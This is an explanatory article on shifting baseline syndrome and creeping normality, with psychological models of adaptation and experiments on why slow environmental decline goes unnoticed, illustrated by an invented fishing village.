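# Shifting baseline syndrome and creeping normality as models of unnoticed decline

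## What the two ideas claim

Shifting baseline syndrome is a progressive change, usually across generations, in what people accept as the normal state of their environment. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly introduced the term in 1995 in a one-page essay, "Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries". He argued that each generation of fisheries scientists took the stock sizes and species mix at the start of its career as the baseline for judging later changes. The stocks had shrunk further by the time the next generation began work, and that generation took the smaller stocks as its baseline. Each generation could therefore measure the losses during its own working life correctly and still miss most of the total decline.

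Pauly later extended the idea from fisheries scientists to society as a whole. In Mission Blue's *Shifting Baselines*, an interview about a talk he gave on a 2010 voyage to the Galápagos, he said that other speakers were covering the decline of ocean life and that he wanted to add what "explains why we do not perceive this shift". Badly chosen reference points will lead a profession to set poor targets, but they may keep a whole society from seeing that it needs targets at all.

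Jared Diamond described a related idea in *Collapse* (2005), a book about why societies fail. In creeping normality, people accept a slow, fluctuating decline because each year differs little from the last. Diamond called this "creeping normalcy" and credited the phrase to politicians. He used "landscape amnesia" to mean forgetting how different the surroundings looked 50 years earlier, and he suspected that it helped to explain why Easter Islanders felled their last palm.

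Pauly's mechanism depends on turnover, as experienced people retire and their baseline is lost. Diamond's can work even when the same people stay. He spent the summers of 1953 and 1956 in Montana's Big Hole Basin and remembered a band of snow on the mountains even in midsummer. When he came back in 1998, the band was almost gone. Friends who lived in Montana were less aware of the change than he was, and he thought this was because they compared each year with the previous few. The anecdote illustrates the mechanism but does little to establish it, since it rests on two remembered summers and Diamond himself stresses how widely the weather swings from year to year.

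The psychologist Peter Kahn came to a third version by interviewing children. In a 1995 study recounted in his *Environmental Amnesia*, he and Batya Friedman talked with 72 first, third and fifth graders from an inner-city Black community in Houston. Two-thirds of the children said they knew about air and water pollution, and they could often explain both well. Only one-third thought Houston had either, although the city smelled of its oil refineries on many days. Kahn's explanation is that people recognize pollution by comparing it with something cleaner, and these children had little to compare it with. Other explanations fit too. For example, children may learn "pollution" as a word for something that happens elsewhere. Kahn reports no comparison group from a cleaner city.

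Kahn went on to describe environmental generational amnesia, in which each generation takes the nature it meets in childhood as the normal, healthy state, so as the environment worsens, each generation starts from a lower standard. The ecologists Masashi Soga and Kevin Gaston (2024), in *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*, treat Kahn's term and Pauly's as two names for the same thing. Kahn (2026) disagrees in *Reflections on: The Importance of Children Interacting with Big Nature*. He argues that Pauly and Diamond both suppose that historical records and current knowledge can correct a faulty baseline, while one formed in early childhood is deeper and harder to change. An experiment could help test this by showing people a trustworthy record of past conditions and measuring whether their idea of normal changes. Kahn describes the research on his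 version as consistent but still modest in size.

### One village, three fishers

An invented fishing village helps to separate several things that are easy to confuse in a survey of memories. The harbor office's records show an average catch of 100 kg of cod per boat per day in 1972, 60 kg in 1995, 35 kg in 2020 and 30 kg now. Marit is 72 and began fishing in 1972, Johan is 49 and began in 1995, and Elin is 24 and began in 2020. A visitor asks each of them what a normal day's catch is in these waters.

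Elin answers 35 kg. Her memory is accurate and she has forgotten nothing, but she lacks knowledge that Marit once had and never passed on. This is generational amnesia, in which younger people hold a different baseline because knowledge of earlier conditions did not reach them. If Marit had told Elin about the 1970s and Elin had believed it, there would be no amnesia, even though Elin has never seen a 100 kg day.

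Johan also answers 35 kg and adds that it has been about that for as long as he has fished, but the average in his first year was 60 kg. His is a case of personal amnesia, in which one person updates their own baseline and forgets that earlier conditions were different. Between 1995 and 2020 the catch fell by 1 kg a year, which may well be below his difference threshold, the smallest difference between two stimuli that a person detects reliably. His sense of an ordinary catch may also work as an adaptation level, the neutral point of a scale of judgment, set by a weighted average of past and present stimuli. If so, it would have fallen along with the catch. Personal amnesia differs from hedonic adaptation, the fading of good or bad feeling when a changed condition persists, because a fisher can stop minding the smaller catch and still remember the 60 kg.

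Marit answers 200 kg. Catches were better in her youth, but only half as large as she says. A memory illusion is remembering a change that did not happen, or remembering a change as larger than it was. The error can also spread through a group. Suppose the record stood at 100 kg in every year since 1972, yet the whole village agreed that the fishing was getting worse. That would be an illusory decline, a belief that something is getting worse when comparable measurements over time show no decline.

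Without the harbor record, the visitor has three numbers, 200, 35 and 35, and cannot tell which are wrong. Marit's account implies that the catch fell by 85 percent, but the record shows a fall of 70 percent. The criteria that Sarah Papworth and colleagues proposed in 2009 for identifying the syndrome therefore require data on the actual change as well as on people's perceptions of it.

Generational amnesia shows up in a survey as a gap between the answers of old and young people, but personal amnesia closes that gap. If everyone in the village were like Johan, fishers of all ages would name the same recent catch, even though the village had forgotten its past entirely. A gap that reflects real conditions appears only while some older people still remember the past, so a survey that finds generational amnesia this way has also found people who could correct it.

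### Four conditions for an unnoticed decline

Pauly, Diamond and Kahn share the claim that people judge change against recent conditions, and that a society can therefore slide a long way without reacting. Put in a form that evidence can test, the claim is that four things hold together:

1. Something really declines, on a measure that people can name.
2. People's baseline moves down with it.
3. No outside record corrects them, because none exists or because nobody consults it.
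4. People fail to respond because they have not noticed, and not for some other reason.

Each can fail while the other three hold, so evidence for one is not evidence for the rest.

Soga and Gaston's earlier review, *Shifting baseline syndrome*, treats environmental degradation as a condition for the syndrome, not as one of its causes. The review also allows that baselines can rise, when an environment recovers and people come to take the better state for granted. Whether a change counts as a decline also depends on the measure. In north-central Arizona, a century of fire exclusion made the ponderosa pine forests denser, and rural residents who lived near them were less willing than others to accept thinning and controlled burns. The researchers inferred that these residents had grown used to dense stands and had trouble seeing a thinned forest as healthy. That may be right, but people who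 live beside a forest have other reasons to dislike deliberate fires. The number of trees went up, so the forest has declined only if the measure is its likeness to the more open forest that came before.

The difficulty grows when the idea is applied outside ecology. Several papers on Kahn's university page, *Environmental Generational Amnesia*, concern "technological nature" such as robot pets and screens that show a live view in place of a window. The worry in these papers is that people who get used to the substitutes will lower their baseline for human flourishing. Flourishing has no unit comparable to the weight of cod recorded by a harbor office, so someone who doubts that it has declined cannot settle the question by looking up past measurements.

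The evidence is broadest for the movement of baselines. In their 2024 synthesis, Soga and Gaston collected 73 studies with 77 measures of how people of different ages perceive their environment. They could assign a direction to 64 of the measures, and in 55 of those the older people had the higher baseline. They counted only the direction of each difference, not its size or statistical significance. Some of the studies also measured how much change people had noticed, although asking what people consider normal is a more direct way to measure a baseline. Marit and Elin should answer the question about change differently even if neither has forgotten anything, because one has watched the catch for 54 years and the other for six.

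Records do not always help people notice a decline. Sometimes they start too late. Soga and Gaston cite an analysis which found that most biodiversity monitoring schemes in Europe began late in the 20th century, after human impacts had already passed half of their current magnitude. Sometimes the people who set the standard do not use the records. Historical sources show human activity on the Dogger Bank, in the North Sea, since before the 16th century, and long declines in its fish, but planners based conservation targets for the area on present-day data alone. An organization may also keep good records but lower the standard it judges them against. This is called normalization of deviance when the organization redefines a breach of its own safety standard as acceptable because no disaster followed.

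Soga and Gaston concede that good data do not always persuade people. Someone who has seen the record and rejects it no longer lacks the information. They may have Kahn's deeper kind of amnesia, they may simply disbelieve the record, or they may have an interest in not believing it.

When someone uses shifting baselines to explain why a society failed to stop a decline, the explanation depends mostly on the link between not noticing and not acting. Not noticing is only one of the failures that Diamond sorts into a loose sequence in *Collapse*: groups do not anticipate a problem, do not perceive it once it has arrived, do not try to solve it once they have perceived it, or try and do not succeed. Creeping normality is one cause of the failure to perceive a problem. In an earlier talk, *Why Do Some Societies Make Disastrous Decisions?*, Diamond names two others, neither of which requires a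 baseline to shift. Some problems are literally invisible at their origin, such as the exhaustion of soil nutrients before chemical analysis existed. In other cases the managers are too far away to see the problem, like the executives in Seattle who may not know that their Montana forests have weeds.

A bigger problem for the claim is that Diamond judged the most common failure to be not trying to solve a problem people have noticed. Until 1971, mining companies in Montana could close a mine and leave copper, arsenic and acid leaking into the rivers, because no state law required them to clean up. According to Diamond, the companies had correctly worked out that the mess would cost them nothing. Likewise, all three fishers in the village might know the harbor record by heart and still keep fishing, because each expects a neighbor to catch any cod left in the water. An outsider could not tell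 their village from one that had forgotten its earlier catches.

The large synthesis does not show which kind of village is more common. Soga and Gaston open it by asking why society tolerates the destruction of nature, and offer shifting baselines as one possible answer. They excluded studies that measured only people's support for environmental action or willingness to take it, to avoid confusing attitudes with baselines. That choice was sound for their purpose, but it means that the 55 results out of 64 concern what people consider normal, not what they would do if they knew about the decline. Evidence on that has to come from comparisons between people who learn of a decline and people who do not, or from historical cases that show who knew what, and when.

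The claim comes up in writing on artificial intelligence (AI) because some authors expect harm from AI to build up slowly. Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) includes a "slow-rolling catastrophe" among its scenarios, and later work on "gradual disempowerment" describes people losing influence over economies and governments. AI-driven drift is a convenient general name for slow change in institutions, skills, habits or values that results from wide use of AI, with no single decisive event. Critics ask whether people would fail to notice such a change, or would notice it and carry on.

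## How a person's sense of normal follows recent experience

When Johan says that 35 kg is a normal day's catch, he is not consulting a formula, but the psychologist Harry Helson thought that a formula could predict answers like his. In Helson's lifting experiments, people called each of a series of small weights light, medium or heavy. For each person some weight felt neither light nor heavy, and Helson named this neutral point the adaptation level. In papers from 1947 onwards and a book in 1964, he argued that it is an average over three kinds of stimulus: the focal ones that the person is judging, the background ones present at the same time, and whatever remains of past experience. He averaged the logarithms of the weights, not the weights themselves. As Frederick and Loewenstein (1999), in *Hedonic Adaptation*, explain, he assumed that felt magnitude rises with the logarithm of physical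 magnitude. With A for the adaptation level, S for the focal stimuli, K for the background and R for past experience, the formula is:

log A = p log S + q log K + r log R, where p + q + r = 1

Suppose p is 0.5 and q and r are 0.25 each. Someone judges weights that center on 200 g, is used to handling about 200 g, and lifts a 200 g comparison weight before each judgment. Their neutral point is 200 g, so a 250 g weight feels rather heavy. If the experimenter replaces the comparison weight with one of 800 g, the neutral point rises to about 283 g and the same 250 g weight feels light. An ordinary average would have put the neutral point at 350 g, but using logarithms reduces the effect of extreme values. In a 1967 study of lifted weights, Viktor Sarris found that extremes have even less effect than Helson's theory implies. People also seem to average only over things they see as belonging together.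 In a 1953 experiment, earlier weights affected later judgments much more when they were ordinary brass laboratory weights than when they were metal trays of the same mass.

S. S. Stevens, a sensation researcher, objected in 1958 that some of Helson's evidence showed only a change of labels. A person who has been lifting heavy weights may call the next one "light" even though it feels the same as it would have before. Likewise, a fisher who calls a poor catch normal may have changed what he means by "normal" rather than his idea of what the sea can yield. Some experiments avoid labels. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, a conference abstract, describes a task in which people judged how similar colors were without naming them. When 90 percent of the colors came from one category, the similarity judgments shifted too.

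In Allen Parducci's range-frequency theory, the main rival to Helson's, people judge an item by its position between the lowest and highest items they have in mind and by its rank among them, rather than by comparing it with the average. Frederick and Loewenstein illustrate this with a traveling salesman who earns $0, $95, $100, $100 and $90 on his first five days. The last day was good by range, since $90 is nine-tenths of the way from his worst day to his best, but bad by rank, since he earned less on only one day. If he gives range and rank equal weight, he will score the day at 0.575 on a scale from 0 to 1, slightly above the midpoint.

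The two theories make different predictions about a steady decline. If each year's catch is smaller than the last, this year's is the lowest by both range and rank, however far back the fisher thinks. Under range-frequency theory, he should rate every year as the worst he knows, and give the same rating whether the catch has fallen by 5 kg or 50 kg. Under Helson's theory, his rating depends on how far the catch is below his average. Neither theory implies that a smooth decline feels normal while it is happening.

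### A baseline that lags behind

Both theories lack an explicit account of time. As Frederick and Loewenstein point out, neither clearly separates the effect of a fancy dinner last week from that of one last year. A common remedy is to let the baseline move part of the way toward the latest experience in each period:

new baseline = a × last period's level + (1 − a) × old baseline

If a is 1, the baseline is the previous level, and if a is 0, the baseline never moves. Frederick and Loewenstein work through a week with a at 0.5 and a starting baseline of 3. The level could be hours of sunshine or the number of encyclopedias a salesman sells.

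| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 3 | 5 | 12 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Baseline | 3 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 5.5 | 5.25 |
| Felt difference | 0 | +2 | +8 | −4 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.25 |

The level is 5 on both Tuesday and Friday, but Tuesday is a good day and Friday is a bad one because Wednesday's 12 raised the baseline. After Friday, the disappointment halves each day.

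For a slow decline it is easier to let time run continuously. Call the current level x and the baseline B, and let B move toward x at the rate (x − B)/τ. The constant τ measures how slowly the person adapts: after a single sudden change, the baseline closes about 63 percent of the gap in τ years. Now let x fall by c a year, starting from a point where B and x are equal. The felt shortfall g is the gap B − x. The decline adds c to it each year and adaptation takes away g/τ, so:

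dg/dt = c − g/τ, which gives g = cτ(1 − e^(−t/τ))

At first the shortfall grows almost as fast as the loss. As it grows, adaptation removes more of it each year, until adaptation removes as much as the decline adds and the shortfall levels off at cτ. The table shows a decline from 100 with c = 2 and τ = 5.

| Years | Current level | Total loss | Baseline | Felt shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
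| 5 | 90 | 10 | 96.3 | 6.3 |
| 10 | 80 | 20 | 88.6 | 8.6 |
| 20 | 60 | 40 | 69.8 | 9.8 |
| 40 | 20 | 80 | 30 | 10 |

The loss quadruples between year 10 and year 40, but the felt shortfall grows by only about 16 percent. If the decline stops at year 40, the felt shortfall drops to 1.4 by year 50, although the whole loss of 80 remains.

The same loss feels larger when it happens faster. At 4 units a year, a loss of 80 takes 20 years and leaves a felt shortfall of 19.6. At half a unit a year, it takes 160 years, far longer than a working life, and the felt shortfall would never exceed 2.5 even for someone who lived through all of it.

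This is an illustrative model with made-up values of c and τ, and it does not show that real baselines follow this equation. The felt shortfall settles at 10, not at zero, so things are always somewhat worse than a person living through the decline is used to. The person notices this only if cτ is above their difference threshold, and complains only if cτ is larger than the gap they will put up with. If cτ is below that level, they will not complain however much more is lost at the same pace.

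Researchers have tried to measure the lag in a few areas. Frances Moore and colleagues studied it for unusual temperatures in 2019, and the economist Bernard van Praag studied it for income. Van Praag asked people which incomes they would call very bad, bad, insufficient, sufficient, good and very good, and took the midpoint between "insufficient" and "sufficient" as their adaptation level. In British data, this year's income had a weight of 0.75 in that standard, last year's 0.16 and next year's 0.09. Taken at face value, these weights mean that a household whose income drops from 100 to 80, and is expected to stay there, will put the dividing line at about 83 within a year. Part of this fast adjustment may be practical, since a family that has moved to a cheaper home needs less.

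Other evidence suggests that baselines resist moving down. Strahilevitz and Loewenstein proposed in 1998 that people adapt more quickly to improvements than to deteriorations. If so, τ is longer in a decline, and a τ of 10 would raise the final shortfall in the example from 10 to 20. Some baselines hardly move at all. In the memoirs of Russians who lost their wealth fleeing the 1917 revolution, Parducci found that they felt poor for the rest of their lives because they kept comparing what they had with what they used to have. These memoirists were probably not typical of people who lose a fortune, and they could date their loss to a particular upheaval, which people in a slow decline cannot do.

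People may also keep more than one baseline. Frederick and Loewenstein imagine a woman who earned $20,000 for six years and $50,000 for two before moving to a job that pays $40,000. They think she is more likely to compare her new pay sometimes with one earlier salary and sometimes with the other than with a blend of the two. If fishers do the same, Marit could call a 30 kg catch ordinary when she is on the quay and a disgrace when she talks about the 1970s, and her answer to a survey would depend on which baseline the question brought to mind.

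### What people get used to

*Harry Helson's Adaptation-Level Theory, Happiness Treadmills, and Behavioral Economics* (Edwards, 2018) traces how Helson's theory spread from laboratory work on perception into behavioral psychology and then economics. In the best-known step, Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell applied the theory to happiness in 1971. Their "hedonic treadmill" is the strong form of hedonic adaptation, in which good and bad events affect people's feelings only briefly and the feelings always return completely to neutral.

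Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman tested the idea in *Lottery winners and accident victims* (1978). They compared 22 lottery winners with 22 controls and 29 people paralyzed in accidents. The winners, who had each won between $50,000 and $1 million within the previous year, rated their happiness at 4.0 out of 5, against 3.8 for the controls. They also took less pleasure in everyday events than the controls did. The accident victims rated their happiness at 2.96, which many readers took as proof of remarkable adaptation because it was above the middle of the scale.

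The study of lottery winners and paralyzed accident victims is weak evidence because the samples were small and nobody had measured these people's happiness before the win or the accident. The paralyzed group was also clearly less happy than the controls. Diener, Lucas and Scollon (2006), in *Beyond the Hedonic Treadmill*, recalculated the difference from the original data as about 0.75 standard deviations, which most psychologists would call large. The accident victims' ratings might even overstate how well they were doing, if they judged themselves against other paralyzed people rather than the general population.

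Frederick and Loewenstein's review found that people adapt to some conditions but not to others. Most prisoners adjusted after a hard start, although their distress tended to rise again near the end of a sentence, presumably because they had begun to compare prison with the freedom ahead. Adaptation to noise was not evident when the psychologist Neil Weinstein interviewed residents four months and sixteen months after a highway opened nearby. Their irritation had not fallen between the interviews, and the share who expected never to adjust had risen from 30 to 52 percent. This counts against any general rule that people stop minding a degraded environment. However, the highway opened all at once, and a slow increase in traffic might have irritated residents less.

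Progressive disease is closer to a slow decline. The review reports less evidence of adaptation to multiple sclerosis and rheumatoid arthritis than to paralysis. Frederick and Loewenstein suggest that people with these diseases may be adapting all the time, but too slowly to keep up with new symptoms. The lag model gives the same result, because a condition that keeps getting worse leaves a persistent shortfall, unlike a stable one. Adaptation is hard to confirm in practice. If a pollutant doubles and people's rating of the air drops from 4 to 3 on a five-point scale, nobody can tell whether they have adapted or become more sensitive without knowing how far the rating would have dropped without either change.

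Unlike Brickman's study, later ones followed the same people from before an event to years after it. Diener and colleagues describe several by Richard Lucas and others, most of which used a large German panel survey. On average, people adapted to marriage within a few years. Widowed people took about eight years to come close to their earlier life satisfaction and did not quite reach it. Divorce and unemployment also had lasting effects, and people who had lost a job remained less satisfied even after they found another. Lucas followed people who became disabled for an average of seven years before and seven years after onset. Those certified as fully disabled scored 1.20 standard deviations below their own earlier level and recovered very little.

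These findings led to what the handbook chapter *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being* describes as a paradigm shift, after which psychologists generally accepted that most people's happiness is fairly stable but that lasting changes do happen. More recently, a book chapter from Replication Index (2026) argues that the old theory cannot explain couples who live happily together for 50 years. That example counts against complete adaptation, though a long marriage changes over time and so is not a constant stimulus.

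In the marriage study, the change in satisfaction also varied between people, almost as much as satisfaction itself had varied beforehand. Some people ended up well above their old level and others well below it, so the average change was close to zero. If responses to a slow decline vary as much, a population with a short average lag could still contain people who compare the present with the distant past.

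### Feeling, judging and remembering

The microbiologist René Dubos wrote in 1965 that millions of city dwellers "no longer mind the stench of automobile exhaust" and "regard it as normal to be trapped in automobile traffic". The first remark is about feeling and the second about judgment. People may also have forgotten that the air was ever cleaner, which is a matter of memory. In *The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation*, Emiliussen, Christiansen and colleagues argue that researchers have modeled hedonic adaptation too closely on the way a nose gets used to a smell. In their view it covers many processes, including judgment and background assumptions, and there is no reason to expect them all to change at the same speed.

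Feelings do not all move together either. In one study of bereaved spouses, tearfulness fell sharply during the first year but reported depression did not. Diener and colleagues leave open whether satisfaction with life adapts more slowly than mood. (Whether someone who no longer minds a loss is still worse off for it is a separate question, which philosophers discuss under the name of adaptive preferences.)

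Someone who has stopped minding a loss may still react to the next one. Frederick and Loewenstein distinguish a shift in the neutral point from desensitization, which weakens all responses. A new prisoner in a seven-foot cell hardly cares about moving to a nine-foot one, since both are miserable. Once the seven-foot cell has become his neutral point, the two extra feet matter a great deal to him. A desensitized prisoner would not care about them. In a slow decline, people whose neutral point has shifted should still object to a sudden further loss, while desensitized people might not.

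The happiness studies provide little evidence about whether people's idea of a normal environment changes, because they measure satisfaction, mostly after sudden events that nobody forgets. Van Praag's income question comes closer, because people answer it by saying where they would set the standard. For the village, the cleanest approach would be to ask Johan how he feels about today's catch, what he would call a normal one, and what he landed in 1995.

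The answer to the third question is the hardest to rely on. Frederick and Loewenstein warn that when people recall how they used to feel, they may be reconstructing it from their own theories of how feelings change. *How many calories were in those hamburgers again?* found that memory for plain quantities shifts too, and that the values people remembered depended on how densely the values they had seen were packed together. The thousands of smaller catches since Johan's first season may likewise have shifted his memory of it, though remembering the calories in hamburgers is very different from remembering 25 years of cod catches.

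## Why slow change is hard to detect

If Johan never noticed the catch falling, his memory had little to preserve. Whether he could have noticed depends partly on how small a difference people can detect. In the 1830s the German physiologist Ernst Heinrich Weber found that this depends on the amount they start with. A person who can just tell 102 g from 100 g will need a difference of about 20 g to tell two weights of around 1 kg apart. Weber's law states that the difference threshold is a roughly constant fraction of the starting amount:

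ΔI / I = k

Here, I is the starting amount, ΔI is the difference threshold, and k is a constant that varies between the senses. The law holds less well for very faint and very strong stimuli.

Suppose a person can detect a difference in weight only when it reaches 2 percent. If they lift a series of weights that starts at 100 g and rises by 1 percent at each of 50 steps, neighboring weights will feel alike because each step is half the threshold. The last one weighs 100 × 1.01⁵⁰, or about 164 g, and anyone who lifted it right after the first would notice the difference. Fifty steps of 1 percent in the other direction would reduce the weight by about 40 percent.

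In this example, people can detect a large change that comes in small steps if they compare each weight with the first. The third weight is already 2.01 percent heavier than the first, which is just over the threshold. Someone who keeps the first weight on the table and compares every new one with it will notice the difference after two steps, while someone who compares each weight only with the one before may not notice it after 50. Memory and records matter so much because they let people compare the present with the starting point.

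A difference threshold is also not a sharp cutoff. Psychologists often set it at the difference that people judge correctly 75 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50 percent. In a standard model of sensory noise, people judge a difference half that size correctly about 63 percent of the time. If the lifter had to answer "heavier" or "lighter" at each of the 50 steps, about 32 of the answers would be "heavier". Guessing would produce at least that many only about 3 percent of the time. Each answer would feel like a guess, but the tally would be fairly good evidence that the weights were rising.

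Weber's law also implies that Johan's decline should have become easier to notice as his catch shrank. The yearly loss of 1 kg was 1.7 percent of his starting catch but 2.9 percent of his final catch. With a threshold of 2 percent, the loss would have become detectable in 2005, when his average catch dropped to 50 kg. That assumes he could compare consecutive yearly averages as accurately as people compare two weights in a laboratory.

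### A trend hidden in noise

Real catches vary from day to day. Suppose Johan's daily catch has a standard deviation of 20 kg and he fishes 150 days a year. Even with a perfect logbook, the difference between two yearly averages would have a standard error of about 2.3 kg, more than twice the yearly loss. More years of data would help him detect the decline.

The number of years follows from the usual method of fitting a straight line. Let conditions change by c a year, and let each year scatter around the trend with standard deviation σ, independently of the others. After n years, the standard error of the fitted slope is about σ√(12/n³). By a common convention, researchers treat a trend as detected when it is at least twice its standard error. Setting c equal to 2σ√(12/n³) and solving for n gives:

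n³ = 48σ²/c²

For a local warming of 0.03 °C a year and yearly noise of 1 °C, n is about 38 years. Even after 38 years, the estimated slope has only about an even chance of passing the test, because random error is as likely to lower it as to raise it. Reaching an 80 percent chance takes about 48 years. The table shows how the wait depends on the trend and the noise.

| Trend (°C a year) | Yearly noise (°C) | Years until the trend is two standard errors | Total warming by then (°C) |
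|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 1 | 24 | 1.4 |
| 0.03 | 1 | 38 | 1.1 |
| 0.015 | 1 | 60 | 0.9 |
| 0.03 | 0.25 | 15 | 0.4 |

A slower trend takes longer to detect, but less change has accumulated by the time it is detected. Slowness therefore doesn't put someone with a complete record at the disadvantage that creeping normality implies. This no longer holds if the record covers only recent years. With ten years of data and noise of 1 °C, the standard error of the slope is 0.11 °C a year, almost four times the warming trend of 0.03 °C a year. If each new year replaces the oldest one in the record, the error stays that large however long the warming continues. Diamond's friends in Montana would have been in this position if they really compared each year with only the previous few.

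The last row shows why institutions can detect trends that residents cannot. Averaging over many places reduces the noise, though the reduction is limited because neighboring places tend to have warm years together.

Someone who doesn't notice a slow change can therefore be reading weak evidence correctly. A person who has lived in a town for 15 years may be right to say they cannot tell whether it is warming, but would go beyond the evidence by saying it is not. Johan's failure to notice is harder to excuse. If his yearly averages scatter by 5 kg around the trend, then by the formula a logbook would have revealed the loss in about 11 years, and by 2020 he had fished for 25.

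The two-standard-error convention is meant to limit false alarms, but waiting to meet it can do harm when a decline is hard to reverse. People who know of a cause, such as rising greenhouse gas concentrations, have good reason to expect warming before local temperature readings confirm it. However, a lower standard of evidence produces more false alarms, and people can already think a problem is growing when it isn't. In prevalence-induced concept change, for example, they widen a category as clear examples of it become rarer.

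### Changes in plain view

People can also miss a change when there is no noise to hide it. Change blindness is psychologists' term for the failure to notice large changes in a scene. The early experiments all hid the change behind a brief interruption, such as a blank screen or an eye movement. Simons, Franconeri and Reimer (2000), in *Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption*, removed the interruption. Their participants watched a photograph for 12 seconds while one object slowly faded in or out, then clicked where they thought the change had happened. They knew that something would change and were looking for it.

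For comparison, other participants saw the second picture replace the first either instantly or after a quarter-second blank screen. Another group saw only one picture from each pair and guessed what the experimenters might alter. A second experiment used objects that changed color. The table gives the percentage of changes that people located correctly.

| | Instant swap | Gradual change | Blank screen between | Guess from one picture |
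|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object appears or disappears | 97 | 64 | 57 | 16 |
| Object changes color | 92 | 31 | 41 | 20 |

Each group had only 9 to 13 people, so the difference between 64 and 57 percent could easily be due to chance. The color result is more striking, because people did worse when the change was in front of them the whole time. If the people who missed a color change guessed as well as the guessing group, people really saw only about 14 percent of the gradual color changes.

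Participants could see the change if they attended to the right spot, and larger changes were no easier to find, so the difference threshold does not explain these failures. Simons and colleagues suspect that people expect any visible change to catch their eye and so make little effort to memorize the scene. One person in a pilot study got around this problem by studying the opening picture, shutting her eyes until the film ended, and then comparing the final picture with what she remembered.

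Frey, Koenig and colleagues (2024), in *A novel, semi-automatic procedure for generating slow change blindness stimuli*, found much lower detection rates among people who did not know what kind of change to expect. The 923 participants each watched a 20-second cartoon in which a large central object took 16 seconds to change color. One to three smaller features also changed, each within a second. Viewers knew only that some features might change. They reported 44 percent of the quick changes but only 12 percent of the slow ones, even though the researchers counted any mention of a change in the large object as a detection.

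Nobody had noticed the slow change from yellow to orange in three of the cartoons, even though the colors were different enough to tell apart. When the same change took one second, nearly 80 percent of a new group reported it. In a later experiment with no quick changes to distract anyone, 58 people watched three cartoons each and noticed 4 of the 174 slow changes. That rate of 2.3 percent is a poor guide to how often people notice slow changes in general, because Frey and colleagues were trying to build films in which people miss the change. The participants also worked online without supervision, and some might have noticed more if they had tried harder.

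These films last seconds, so their viewers could in principle have watched the color change, but a fish stock shrinks too slowly for anyone to watch. A person living through a slow decline has to compare the present with a memory or a record, and the experiments suggest that people may not store what they would need for the comparison, because they trust themselves to notice changes.

### Temperatures and frozen lakes

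A graph removes much of this difficulty by showing the beginning and end of a trend side by side. In *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025) tested whether the kind of graph still makes a difference. They told 799 people in the United States about Townsville, a fictional town where people skate on the lake in winter. About half saw a graph of the average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019. The others saw a graph of whether the lake froze each year. The researchers generated the graphs in pairs with equally strong correlations over time, and the underlying change was steady in both.

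On a scale from 1 to 10, people who saw the temperatures rated the impact of climate change on the town at 6.6 on average, and people who saw the lake data rated it at 7.5, a difference of 0.40 standard deviations. The lake group also thought the temperature had changed more (7.3 against 6.6), although they had seen no temperatures. The difference in impact ratings held in a replication with 440 people. It also held in a test with 301 people when Liu and colleagues drew a trend line through the temperatures, so overlooking the trend probably does not explain the temperature group's lower ratings.

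People who saw the temperature graph gave an average rating of 6.6, which is above the middle of the scale, so they were not indifferent. The higher rating is not necessarily more accurate, since there is no correct answer for how much climate change has affected an imaginary town.

Liu and colleagues proposed that the lake graph creates an illusion of a changepoint, a moment when the pattern suddenly shifts. In a second experiment, with 398 people, 73 percent of those who saw lake data reported a changepoint, compared with 56 percent of those who saw temperatures, although the data contained none. The lake group also agreed more closely on when the shift occurred. In both groups, people who reported a changepoint rated the impact of climate change higher, but this does not show that the illusion raised their ratings, because people who already found the trend striking may have been more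 likely to report a changepoint. The question also described a changepoint as a "pronounced deviation from the typical pattern", which might fit a single odd winter.

A statistical model helps to explain the difference. It assumes that one sudden shift took place and calculates how probable each date is. If all dates are equally likely beforehand, then:

P(shift after year i | data) ∝ P(years 1 to i | θ₁) × P(years i + 1 to N | θ₂)

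For the lake, θ₁ and θ₂ are the chances of freezing before and after the shift. Suppose they are 80 percent and 20 percent, and that in ten winters the lake froze in the first, second, fourth, fifth and eighth. This record is four times as likely if the shift came after the fifth winter as if it came after the second. The later date fits the ice in winters four and five better, although it fits the ice-free third winter less well.

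The model treats temperatures as normally distributed, with an average that shifts and a variance that stays the same. It can therefore count a gradual rise as ordinary variance. It can't do this with the freezing data, which have no separate variance because the chance of freezing also determines the amount of scatter. In 30 simulated pairs of series, the model concentrated its probability on fewer dates for the lake than for the temperatures. When Liu and colleagues deliberately set the temperature variance 2.6 times too low, the model also picked out particular dates in the temperature series. Because the model has no option for a steady trend, its results show only that the best date for a jump stands out more in the lake data, not that the data favor a jump over a gradual change.

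In a third experiment, 247 people saw real records from one of five lakes. The lake graphs again led to higher impact ratings than the temperature graphs (7.76 against 6.71). This time, Liu and colleagues did not match the trends in strength and had picked the lakes with the strongest trends in freezing, so clearer trends in the lake graphs may explain part of the difference. Emotion may also contribute, because people care about skating. In a further test with 200 people, the same two-valued data had less effect when labeled "above 29 °F" and "below 29 °F" than when the labels referred to freezing, but only when the trend was unclear.

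Reading a graph for a minute or two is very different from living through 80 winters. The reader does not have to remember the early winters or decide to compare them with recent ones, and has no time to get used to a lake without ice. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest experiments that present the data one piece at a time. They also cite a survey in Florida, in which many residents could not detect temperature increases over five years. This is unsurprising given the trend formula, because even if yearly temperatures there scatter by only 0.5 °C, a five-year trend must be about 0.3 °C a year to reach two standard errors, which is ten times the rate in the earlier example.

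The project began partly with a real lake, Lake Carnegie in Princeton. According to *Informing the Boiling Frog*, the researchers' account of their work, Grace Liu was an undergraduate at Princeton when she realized that the lake had not frozen for several years in a row. She learned from long-term residents and newspaper archives that skating there had declined sharply over the past century, and that people felt the loss. An event that either happens or doesn't, such as a lake freezing, may well be easier to remember than an average temperature. Even so, Liu needed those residents and archives to find out how long the decline had lasted.

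### What happens to the frog

Liu and colleagues call the failure to perceive gradual climate trends the "boiling frog" effect, a name also used in research on how Twitter users react to unusual weather. In the popular story, a frog jumps out of boiling water but, if placed in cool water that slowly heats up, stays until it cooks.

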